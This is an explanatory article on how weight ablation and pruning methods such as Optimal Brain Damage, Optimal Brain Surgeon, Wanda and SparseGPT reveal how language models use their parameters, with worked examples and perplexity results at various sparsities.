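# What weight ablation and pruning show about how language models use their parameters

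## What does it mean to remove a weight, and how is the effect measured?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights (or parameters), numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Ablation means removing or replacing part of a trained model to see how its output changes. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero for every input, usually to make the model smaller or faster.

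Engineers have pruned neural networks since the late 1980s, mostly to save memory and computation. Removing weights is also a way to test what they were doing, and researchers now use it to study how language models compute. Zeroing a large share of a model's weights can leave most of its predictions nearly unchanged, yet zeroing a few particular weights can ruin the same model.

### Where the weights sit

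Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the model's internals in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token starts as a vector, a row of hundreds or thousands of numbers from an embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The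 softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier positions to the current one. A head's query and key matrices determine how much it draws on each earlier position, and its value and output matrices determine what it takes from that position and how it adds this to the stream. The MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. The weights for the sum are one column of a matrix W_in and the fixed vector is one row of a matrix W_out, in the notation of *A Primer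 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Many recent models have a third MLP matrix, the gate.

Each block only adds to the stream, so the logits are also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. Removing a head takes its term out of the sum and slightly changes the input to every later block.

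The MLPs hold most of the weights. If the stream has d numbers, the attention heads in a layer typically share four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. An MLP typically has 4d neurons, as Elhage and colleagues note, so its two matrices hold 8d² weights. For d = 4,096, each layer has 67 million weights in attention and 134 million in the MLP. The imbalance is far greater in mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in each layer and send each token through only a few. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion weights for the larger model, with 114.71 billion in the MLPs and 0.96 billion in attention. The model is designed to use only 5.13 billion weights for each token, leaving out about 96%.

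### Kinds of removal

Researchers usually represent a removal with a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets the weights under the zeros to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, and density is the share kept.

Unstructured removal can set any individual weight to zero. Structured removal deletes whole units, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) sorts the methods by what they delete. Width pruning deletes rows and columns of matrices, such as an MLP neuron's column in W_in and its row in W_out. Head pruning deletes a head's columns in the query, key and value matrices, along with the matching rows of the output matrix. Depth pruning deletes an entire block, so x passes on unchanged instead of becoming x + f(x). This is possible only because the residual stream still gives the next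 block a vector of the size it expects. Semi-structured removal is a compromise that, for instance, sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit.

Unstructured removal usually does less harm than structured removal at the same sparsity, because it can pick weights individually. However, a zero in the middle of a matrix still takes up memory and still enters the multiplication unless special software skips it.

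How a mask is chosen matters as much as its shape, and removing 50% of the weights at random is a very different experiment from removing 50% by a selection rule. Pruning methods rank weights by saliency, an estimate of how much the loss would change without them, and remove the lowest-ranked ones. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) instead chose weights at random, zeroing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one matrix, because they wanted to imitate brain damage and see what kind of faulty language the models produced.

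The mask may also depend on the input. Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, write a static mask as M and a dynamic one as M(x), where x is the vector that the matrix is about to multiply. A static mask deletes weights permanently, while a dynamic mask keeps them all in memory and skips different ones for different tokens. A result for one type may not hold for the other. Suppose there are ten kinds of token, and each kind needs a different tenth of the weights. Then 90% of the weights can be skipped for any given token, but none can be safely deleted.

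### What goes in the place of the removed part

Zero is a natural replacement for a single weight. Roll and colleagues checked that using the matrix's average weight instead causes much the same disturbance, because that average is very close to zero.

Experimenters often remove activations instead of weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes from a particular input, such as a neuron's value or a head's output. Setting an activation to zero is harder to justify than setting a weight to zero. If a neuron's value is near 5 on every text, it carries no information about the text, but changing it to 0 still disturbs every later layer that has adapted to the 5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, which would leave this neuron near 5. Resample ablation, also known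 as an interchange intervention, replaces it with its value on another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resample ablation and cite the argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states that real text would not produce.

Replacing a value with one from another input also changes what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If one runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and swaps in activations from the Louvre prompt, the output changes only if the swapped part responds to which landmark is named. A part that detects that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, does the same thing on both prompts, so it will appear to do nothing, even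 though zeroing it would have shown an effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers need, while spoofing gives them false information, for example by making the input look like a different one. Only the harm from deletion measures what the part contributed. They therefore search for the constant that does the least harm and attribute any further harm from other constants to spoofing. Spoofing can make up most of the measured effect.

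### Measures of the effect

The most common measure of an ablation's effect is the change in loss. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. If an ablation lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.57, the loss rises by 0.051 nats, from 0.511 to 0.562. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even guess among ten tokens. A rise of 0.051 nats in the average loss multiplies perplexity by 1.053, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.53.

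Loss is less sensitive to an ablation when the model is already confident in the correct token. For example, if only two tokens are plausible, an ablation might lower the correct one's logit by 2 relative to the other's. If the correct token's probability was 0.50, it falls to 0.12 and the loss rises by 1.43 nats. If it was 0.99, the same logit change lowers it to 0.93 and raises the loss by 0.06 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation and put more trust in the difference between the two logits.

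Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) groups them with accuracy as capability metrics and contrasts them with distance metrics, which measure how much the altered model's outputs differ from the original's. Capability metrics can miss changes that offset each other. If pruning turns fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same.

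KL divergence measures how far the altered distribution is from the original. It is the sum over the vocabulary of p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) is the altered one. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel out. In the example above, if the other tokens keep their proportions while their total rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the KL divergence is 0.0018 nats, far below the 0.051 by which the loss rose. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. A drop to 0.54 instead of 0.57 doubles the shift and gives 0.0073, about four times as much. A small KL value is therefore less reassuring than a loss change of the same size, although both are in nats.

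The last measure is whether the most probable token stays the same. In the example it does, since 0.57 is more than all the other probabilities combined. If the top two tokens had stood at 0.30 and 0.29, a much smaller disturbance could have swapped them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared this measure with the others on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models, including pruned ones, always feeding the original and the copy the same text. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.03 in the example), with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was a poorer guide, and its values are hard to compare across models or texts. Within one model and one body of text, the share grew roughly with the square root of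 KL, but the coefficient ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. An average KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that 1.3% of the top tokens had changed, or nearly 6%.

### One weight and many weights

If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs that each add 0.01, the sum is 10. Removing any one input lowers the sum to 9.99, a change of 0.1%, so each input seems unimportant when tested alone, but removing half of them lowers the sum to 5.

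In the special case where 1,000 inputs each contribute 0.01 with the same sign, they sum to 10, and removing half of them leaves 5. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical size of the sum is 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32. Removing half the inputs then causes a typical error of 0.01 × √500, or 0.22, which is 71% of the original sum. In general, removing a fraction f of the inputs reduces the sum by a fraction f when the signs are equal. With random signs, the typical error is a fraction √f of the sum, so removing just 1% of the inputs causes an error of 10%. Doubling the surviving weights restores the sum from 5 to 10 when the signs agree, but with random signs it raises the typical error from 0.22 to 0.32, as large as the sum itself.

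Removing a weight often has a milder effect in real networks. Weights contribute different amounts to a neuron's sum, and pruning methods are designed to remove those that contribute little. The neuron's nonlinear function can also remove an error. The ReLU, a common choice, outputs zero for every negative sum, so a shift from −10 to −5 doesn't change the neuron's output.

Sometimes the effect of removing two parts together is not the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a part C that responds if A or B is active. When both are active, removing either one has no effect, but removing both switches C off. Conversely, if two weights contribute +5 and −5 to the same neuron, they cancel out, so removing either one changes the neuron's total input by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

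The statement that certain weights do not matter can mean three different things, and an experiment may support only some of them. The first is that removing any one of the weights alone has little effect. The second is that removing them all together has little effect, which can be shown only by removing that exact set at once. The third and strongest is that the weights are not needed for any input.

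Average loss is a poor test of the claim that a weight is never needed. If removing a weight affects only one token in 10,000 but raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the probability of the correct answer there might fall from 0.60 to 0.004. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats, and a perplexity of 10 would become 10.005, a change too small to notice. One such token is enough to refute the claim, but failing to find one in a test text is much weaker evidence for it, since the text may not have contained any.

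## How can one tell which weights matter without removing each in turn?

The direct way to test a weight is to set it to zero, measure the loss and put the weight back. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues call a ranking made this way the oracle. They could compute it because they removed whole feature maps, the image-network counterpart of neurons, and their network had only 4,224 of them. A language model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion runs, which would take about 250 years at one second each. Pruning methods instead estimate the saliency of every weight at once, from a few quantities that are quick to compute.

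### The slope and curvature of the loss

Let L be the average loss over a body of text and w one of the model's weights. If everything else stays fixed, L traces a smooth curve as w changes. A Taylor expansion approximates such a curve near a point from its slope g and its curvature h there (the first and second derivatives of L with respect to w). Changing the weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about gδ + ½hδ². Setting the weight to zero is a change of δ = −w, so

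ΔL ≈ −gw + ½hw²

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the slope g is zero, so the first-order term, −gw, disappears. But g is an average over many tokens, and it can be zero because the slopes for different tokens cancel. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a slope of +0.2 on one token and −0.2 on another. Removing it lowers the loss on the first token and raises it on the second, by about 0.1 nats each. The average first-order term is zero, although the weight affects both predictions.

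Molchanov and colleagues based a pruning score on this observation. They take the absolute value of the first-order term for each example before averaging, which gives 0.1 in the case above instead of zero. In their experiments on image networks, pruning by this score preserved accuracy better than pruning by the signed change in loss.

The slopes that cancelled still contribute to the second-order term, ½hw². If a language model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next tokens, the curvature h of its loss equals the average squared slope, called the Fisher information. Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel each other. In the example the average squared slope is 0.04, so the estimated average damage is ½ × 0.04 × 0.5², or 0.005 nats, which is a twentieth of the change on either token.

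Real networks are seldom exactly at a minimum of the loss. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained image networks and that keeping the first-order term significantly improves results for some curvature approximations. *WoodFisher* (2020) also reports better results in some cases when the term is kept, even on a fully trained network.

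### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

When several weights change at once, the expansion also contains a term for every pair of them, because the effect of changing one weight can depend on the value of another. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, H. Its diagonal holds each weight's own curvature, and the other entries hold the interactions. For a network of 2,600 weights, H has about 6.5 million entries, which Le Cun, Denker and Solla already considered enormous in *Optimal Brain Damage*. For 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

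Le Cun and colleagues made the problem manageable with three assumptions. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, which removes the first-order term in the expansion of the loss, and that the loss is quadratic, which removes the terms above second order. They also ignored interactions between weights, so the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each. Each weight then has a saliency of ½hw², where w is the weight's value and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

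A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005. The second weight is a fifth the size of the first but has four times the saliency. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights first, would remove the second weight before the first, even though it matters more.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the error far less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the error so much that they could not plot it on the same scale.

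Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the assumptions of a minimum and a quadratic loss but dropped the one about interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, sets one weight to zero and then adjusts all the others to undo as much of the damage as possible. If the deleted weight is number q, the smallest achievable rise in loss is

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its q-th diagonal entry. The best adjustment to the weights is −w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq times the q-th column of H⁻¹. If the Hessian has no off-diagonal entries, the saliency reduces to ½hw² and the other weights stay as they are.

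An example with two weights shows how Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon differ. Suppose both weights equal 1, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in each and an interaction of 0.9 between them, as happens when their inputs nearly always rise and fall together. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one, raises the other from 1 to 1.9, and estimates that the loss will increase by only 0.095. Zeroing one weight without adjusting the other, as an ablation does, would raise the loss by 0.5. A weight with a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score may therefore do little, or it may do a lot that other weights can take over once they are adjusted.

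Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each method deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining didn't restore this ability in the other two. In every problem they examined, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which represent interactions between weights, were large. They describe magnitude pruning as the special case in which all weights have equal curvature and none interact.

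These experiments measured squared error, whereas language models train on the log loss. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, extended the method to general error measures. Hassibi and Stork had already noted that the log loss leads to the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The method is hard to apply to large models because it requires inverting a matrix, and nobody can even store one with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

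### Replacing the model's loss with one layer's error

The methods now common for language models avoid the full Hessian by treating each weight matrix separately. They are designed to keep each matrix's output close to the original, on the assumption that the rest of the model will then behave much as before. This requires running a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model to record the inputs each matrix receives.

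One output of a matrix is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. If the weights change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the output changes by δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …. Squaring this change and adding it up over all the calibration tokens gives the squared error

E = Σ (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …)² = δᵀ(XXᵀ)δ

where δ is the list of weight changes and X is a table of the recorded inputs, with one row per input and one column per token. XXᵀ takes the place of the Hessian, apart from a constant factor. Its diagonal entries are the sums of each input's squares, and its off-diagonal entries are the sums of the products of two inputs. The error is zero at the original weights and cannot be negative, so it has no first-order term. It also has no terms beyond the second order. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula, only an approximation for the model's loss, is therefore exact for E, as Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*,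 point out.

The three usual pruning scores all follow from this expression. If one removes weight j and leaves the others alone, δ_j is −w_j and every other δ is zero. The error is then w_j² times the sum of the squares of input j, and its square root is |w_j| · ‖x_j‖, the size of the weight times the norm of its input. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this score in its method, Wanda. If every input had the same norm, the ranking would depend only on |w_j|, which is magnitude pruning. If the remaining weights can be adjusted, the smallest possible error is w_j²/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj, which is the score in SparseGPT.

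**Magnitude pruning** needs no calibration text, but it can remove important weights when inputs differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 contributes 0.5 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 contributes 10. Magnitude pruning still removes the 0.1 weight first. When Sun and colleagues zeroed half the weights in LLaMA-7B's matrices, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning and to 7.26 with Wanda.

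Magnitude pruning minimizes the squared change to the weights, but the size of that change is a poor guide to how much the output changes. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared error in the weights with error in the activations across nine configurations of a different type of compression. The rank correlation with perplexity was +0.97 for activation error and −0.43 for weight error. The difference is large, although nine configurations is a small sample.

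Wanda prunes a model layer by layer, starting with the first. Sun and colleagues ran 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model and computed the norm of each input to a matrix. They then ranked the weights leading to each output separately and zeroed the lowest-ranked share. They computed the next layer's norms from the pruned layer's outputs, so those norms reflect the effects of the earlier pruning. The method computes no gradients and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

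Wanda ranks weights separately for each output, a choice that the squared error doesn't justify. Removing the lowest-scoring weights across the whole matrix would minimize the sum of individual errors, but it gave a perplexity of 7.95 instead of 7.26. Grouping matters even more for magnitude pruning, whose perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86 when Sun and colleagues compared only weights that share an input. The input's norm is the same for all of these weights, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically.

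**SparseGPT** also adjusts the surviving weights. Doing this exactly takes a lot of computation, because each output loses a different set of weights and so needs its own matrix inverse. A matrix with 4,096 outputs would need 4,096 inversions. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by processing the matrix one column at a time from left to right, where each column holds the weights that share an input. When they zero a weight, they adjust only the weights to its right in the same row. At any column, the weights that can still be adjusted are therefore in the same positions in every row, so all rows can use the same sequence of inverses.

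They choose the mask for 128 columns at a time by applying the score above to the weights as adjusted so far. A weight that has grown to compensate for a deleted neighbour is therefore less likely to be deleted later.

At moderate sparsity, these adjustments add little to a good choice of mask. When Sun and colleagues added them to Wanda on LLaMA-7B, perplexity at 50% sparsity was 7.32, compared with 7.26 without them. At 70% sparsity, the adjustments reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still badly damaged.

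### Where the estimates fail

Saliency estimates the effect of a small change in the weights, so it can be inaccurate for the large changes that pruning makes. In the digit network, the sum of the deleted weights' saliencies predicted the measured error well until Le Cun and colleagues had removed about 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the error rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to interactions between weights, which become more numerous as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which grow once larger weights are deleted. Saliency can also rank weights badly. *Magnificent Minified Models* (2023) found that Optimal Brain Damage did worse than random deletion in its tests, and that the variance of the scores across examples was a more reliable signal than their average.

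Adding up the scores of single weights can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting them together, as the two interacting weights from earlier show. Each has an Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency of 0.095. After the first deletion, however, the remaining weight has grown to 1.9 and nothing is left to compensate for it, so deleting it too raises the loss by another 1.805. Deleting both therefore raises the loss by 1.9, ten times the sum of the two original scores. Low saliencies for many single weights are thus weak evidence that the model can lose them all together.

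SparseGPT recalculates as it goes, but its fixed order causes a related problem. The damage from deleting a weight depends partly on when it is deleted, because weights near the right edge of a matrix have few neighbours left to compensate for them. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, found a matrix in LLaMA2-7B where the error jumped late in the process, at a block of columns with many large weights. The earlier they pruned that block, the smaller the final error. In another matrix, changing the pruning order lowered the relative error at 70% sparsity from 0.088 to 0.072.

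When a model is confident, its loss responds only weakly to small changes in the logits. This saturation causes a different kind of error in methods that use the model's own loss. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the correct one has a probability of 0.999. The loss then has a slope of −0.001 and a curvature of 0.001 with respect to that token's logit. If removing a weight lowers the logit by 10, the Taylor estimate of the damage is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 nats. The probability actually falls to 0.043 and the loss rises by 3.14 nats, about fifty times the estimate, because the loss becomes much steeper away from the starting point where the slope and curvature were measured.

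The layer-wise methods avoid this problem because they never use the loss, but they cannot distinguish a harmful output error from a harmless one of the same size. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) notes that the usual squared error also depends on the scale of the outputs, so a layer with large outputs can have a large error that is small relative to those outputs.

In *OPTIMA*, Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025) tested how much reducing each layer's error helps a pruned model. They took masks from existing methods and solved for the surviving weights that minimise the layer's error, keeping the new values only where they reduced it. Average accuracy improved in 40 of 49 settings, so the layer's error is a useful guide. But on LLaMA 3.1 8B at 50% sparsity, accuracy stayed at 57.02% with SparseGPT's masks and fell from 57.64% to 56.89% with masks from the Thanos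 method.

This may be partly because errors combine as they pass through the model. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compared refitting each matrix separately with refitting several together, including the nonlinear function between them. Both approaches matched the individual matrices about equally well when given the original model's inputs, but the separately fitted matrices accumulated more error when the pruned model ran normally. On LLaMA-3-8B, with two of every four weights removed, perplexity was 19.2 after separate fitting and 10.7 after joint fitting.

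The input norms and XXᵀ describe only the calibration text. If an input is large on computer code and small on web pages, calibrating on web pages makes its weights look unimportant. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with different calibration texts of the same length. With C4, a collection of web pages, the pruned model kept 0.4% of the original model's score on programming tests. With an even mix of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics, it kept 52.3%. But average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 percentage points across the four calibration texts they compared on those tests.

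Earlier work had found only modest effects, but Xu and colleagues point out that it averaged scores across general-knowledge tests and stopped at 50% sparsity. The choice of text made less difference with Wanda, which kept 1.3% of the programming score with C4 and 14.7% with the mix. SparseGPT is probably more sensitive because it uses the text twice, to choose which weights to remove and to set new values for the rest.

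The sample is also small. Xu and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens. If a ReLU neuron stays at zero on all of them, every weight in its row of W_out gets a Wanda score of zero. Wanda then removes those weights first, even if the neuron is active on other text.

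## How much of a language model can be deleted for good?

Pruning had its first large successes on image networks. In *Learning both weights and connections for efficient neural network* (2015), Han, Pool and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights from AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, and retrained the rest. They removed about 89% of the weights without losing accuracy.

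Frankle and Carbin, in *The lottery ticket hypothesis* (2018), asked whether such a small network could have learned the task by itself. They trained image networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the networks again. Networks with 10% to 20% of their weights often matched the full network, but they did worse when the remaining weights started from new random values. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork whose starting values let it learn the task equally well alone. The hypothesis is about what a network needs to learn a task, and the full trained network may still use the weights outside that subnetwork.

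Both experiments deleted some weights and then trained the rest. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so much of the work on language models uses one-shot pruning, which deletes all the chosen weights at once and does no training afterwards.

### Deleting weights without retraining

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT to six models. The table shows the perplexity of three of them, all released by Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 95% sparsity figures come from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested the two LLaMA-2 models. Sparsity here is the share of weights removed from the attention and MLP matrices; the embeddings are not pruned.

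| Model (unpruned perplexity) | Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B (14.61) | Magnitude | 1,818 | 8,692 | 9,592 | 16,000 | 27,000 | – |
| | Wanda | 18.39 | 26.54 | 101.0 | 2,805 | 13,000 | – |
| | SparseGPT | 17.43 | 22.06 | 49.91 | 954.6 | 6,416 | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B (5.47) | Magnitude | 16.00 | 1,920 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 | 170,000 |
| | Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 77.08 | 2,226 | 6,477 | 14,000 |
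| | SparseGPT | 7.00 | 10.20 | 27.77 | 119.4 | 1,369 | 5,619 |
| LLaMA-2-13B (4.88) | Magnitude | 6.82 | 11.82 | 218.1 | 39,000 | 74,000 | 53,000 |
| | Wanda | 5.97 | 8.39 | 45.19 | 1,127 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| | SparseGPT | 6.02 | 8.25 | 19.65 | 94.64 | 1,294 | 3,088 |

When half the weights of OPT-1.3B are deleted, perplexity is 1,818 with magnitude pruning, 17.43 with SparseGPT and 18.39 with Wanda. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, but Wanda doesn't and performs almost as well, so nearly all of the gap between magnitude pruning and SparseGPT comes from which weights each method deletes. Deleting half of this model's weights can therefore do moderate damage or ruin it, even when the weights are chosen by a sensible rule.

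Perplexity makes the decline look more sudden than it is, because it is the exponential of the average loss. SparseGPT raises LLaMA-2-7B's average loss by 0.25 nats at 50% sparsity, 0.62 at 60%, 1.62 at 70%, 3.08 at 80% and 5.52 at 90%. Removing each further tenth of the weights raises the loss by more than the last, but there is no single point at which the model breaks. Even the rise of 0.25 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

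A model that gave each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. From 70% sparsity upwards, the magnitude-pruned LLaMA-2-7B has an even higher perplexity because it makes confident predictions that are wrong.

Multiple-choice tests show the damage earlier. Randrianantenaina and colleagues averaged LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy over seven tests. Three of them offer two answers and the others usually four, so guessing would score about 36%. The unpruned model scored 60.2%. After pruning with SparseGPT, it scored 41.7% at 70% sparsity and 32.5% at 80%, which is no better than guessing.

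The perplexities in the table are only upper limits on the damage that a given sparsity must cause, because there are far too many possible masks to try and an untested one may do better. Randrianantenaina and colleagues lowered some of these limits in a control experiment. They deleted weights in 32 steps, each time ranking all the remaining weights in the model by their size multiplied by the average size of the loss's slope, and didn't adjust the weights they kept. On LLaMA-2-7B this gave a perplexity of 22.52 at 70% sparsity, against 77.08 for Wanda, and 463 at 90%, against 6,477. At 50%, where they used fewer steps, it did worse than Wanda, at 8.31 against 6.92. Much of Wanda's damage at high sparsity was therefore avoidable, although the model was still ruined at 90%.

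### Would random removal do as well?

Comparing these results with random removal would test the claim that most weights do not matter. If deleting a random half of the weights did as little harm as deleting the half with the lowest scores, nearly any half could be deleted and the scores would be pointless. If random removal did far more harm, the results would apply only to the carefully selected set of weights.

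Neither Randrianantenaina and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues tested random removal. Roll and colleagues removed weights at random, but only from one matrix at a time, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when half of every matrix is deleted. Le Cun and colleagues found that random deletion did far more harm than deletion by score, but their digit-recognition network had only 2,600 weights.

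A simple calculation suggests how large the difference should be within one matrix. Suppose that the inputs to the matrix are unrelated to each other, average zero and are equally large, and that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. The squared error in an output, as a share of the output's average square, then equals the deleted weights' share of the sum of all squared weights. Random deletion of a share s of the weights removes a share s of that sum. Deleting the smallest weights removes only

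s − 2c·φ(c)

where c is the size, in standard deviations, below which a share s of the weights falls, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. For s = 0.5, c is 0.674 and φ(c) is 0.318, so the smallest half of the weights holds only 7% of the sum. The typical error is the square root of this share, or 27% of the output's typical size, compared with 71% for random deletion.

The advantage of deleting the smallest weights shrinks as sparsity rises. The smallest 70% of the weights hold 22% of the sum, the smallest 90% hold 56%, and the smallest 95% hold 72%. Under these assumptions, deleting the smallest 90% damages an output more than deleting half the weights at random. This helps explain why a good selection rule is enough at 50% sparsity but not at 90%, where few low-scoring weights remain to delete.

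Real inputs differ greatly in size, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Magnitude pruning cannot replace the missing control either. It should beat random deletion when inputs are equally large, but because it ignores the inputs, it may do worse than random deletion when they differ in size. For whole language models, the one-shot results therefore show that removing a well-chosen half of the weights at once does fairly little damage, but not that removing a typical half would.

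### Why retraining changes the conclusion

Retraining makes much higher sparsity possible. Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B while training it on 524 million tokens over 4,000 steps. In the first 2,000 steps, they deleted weights at regular intervals, quickly at first, then more slowly. They ranked all the weights in the model by Optimal Brain Damage's saliency, estimating the curvature from a running average of squared slopes that the training program already keeps. In the last 2,000 steps, they kept the set of deleted weights fixed and trained the rest.

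At 95% sparsity this gave a perplexity of 13.48, compared with 5,619 for one-shot SparseGPT and 5.47 for the unpruned model. The one-shot masks also received the same amount of training, so each mask can be compared before and after training.

| LLaMA-2-7B | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, no retraining | 44,000 | invalid output | 170,000 | invalid output |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 | invalid output |
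| Magnitude, then retraining | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 | 50.40 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| Gradual deletion during training | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

Retraining changes the weights that remain after pruning and, like the adjustments in Optimal Brain Surgeon, can shift the deleted weights' functions to them. Pruning and retraining LLaMA-2-7B therefore doesn't show that the deleted 95% of its weights contributed little to the original model.

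Retraining can hide how much a model depended on its deleted weights. At 70% sparsity, perplexity before retraining was 44,000 with the magnitude mask and 26.02 with the SparseGPT mask. After retraining, it was 7.72 and 7.74. The weights that magnitude pruning deleted were clearly essential to the original model, which could not predict text without them, but the remaining weights could be retrained to do the task. Good performance after retraining therefore does not show that the deleted weights were unused.

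The weights that remain after pruning don't need to change much. In the control experiment described above, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 463 at 90% sparsity when the remaining weights were left unchanged. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues allowed at most 20 million of them, about 3%, to change, perplexity fell to 20.70. Training the remaining weights also affects which weights score lowest at the next step, so the two models have different masks, and the changes to the remaining weights may not account for the whole improvement.

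The surviving weights may still have held most of what the model had learned, so that training only had to make small corrections, or the training may have built new computations out of what was left. The amount of training supports the first explanation. It used about 67 million tokens, while Meta trained LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion, and a model could hardly learn that much about language from so little text. But the surviving weights hadn't kept everything, as perplexity was still almost four times that of the unpruned model.

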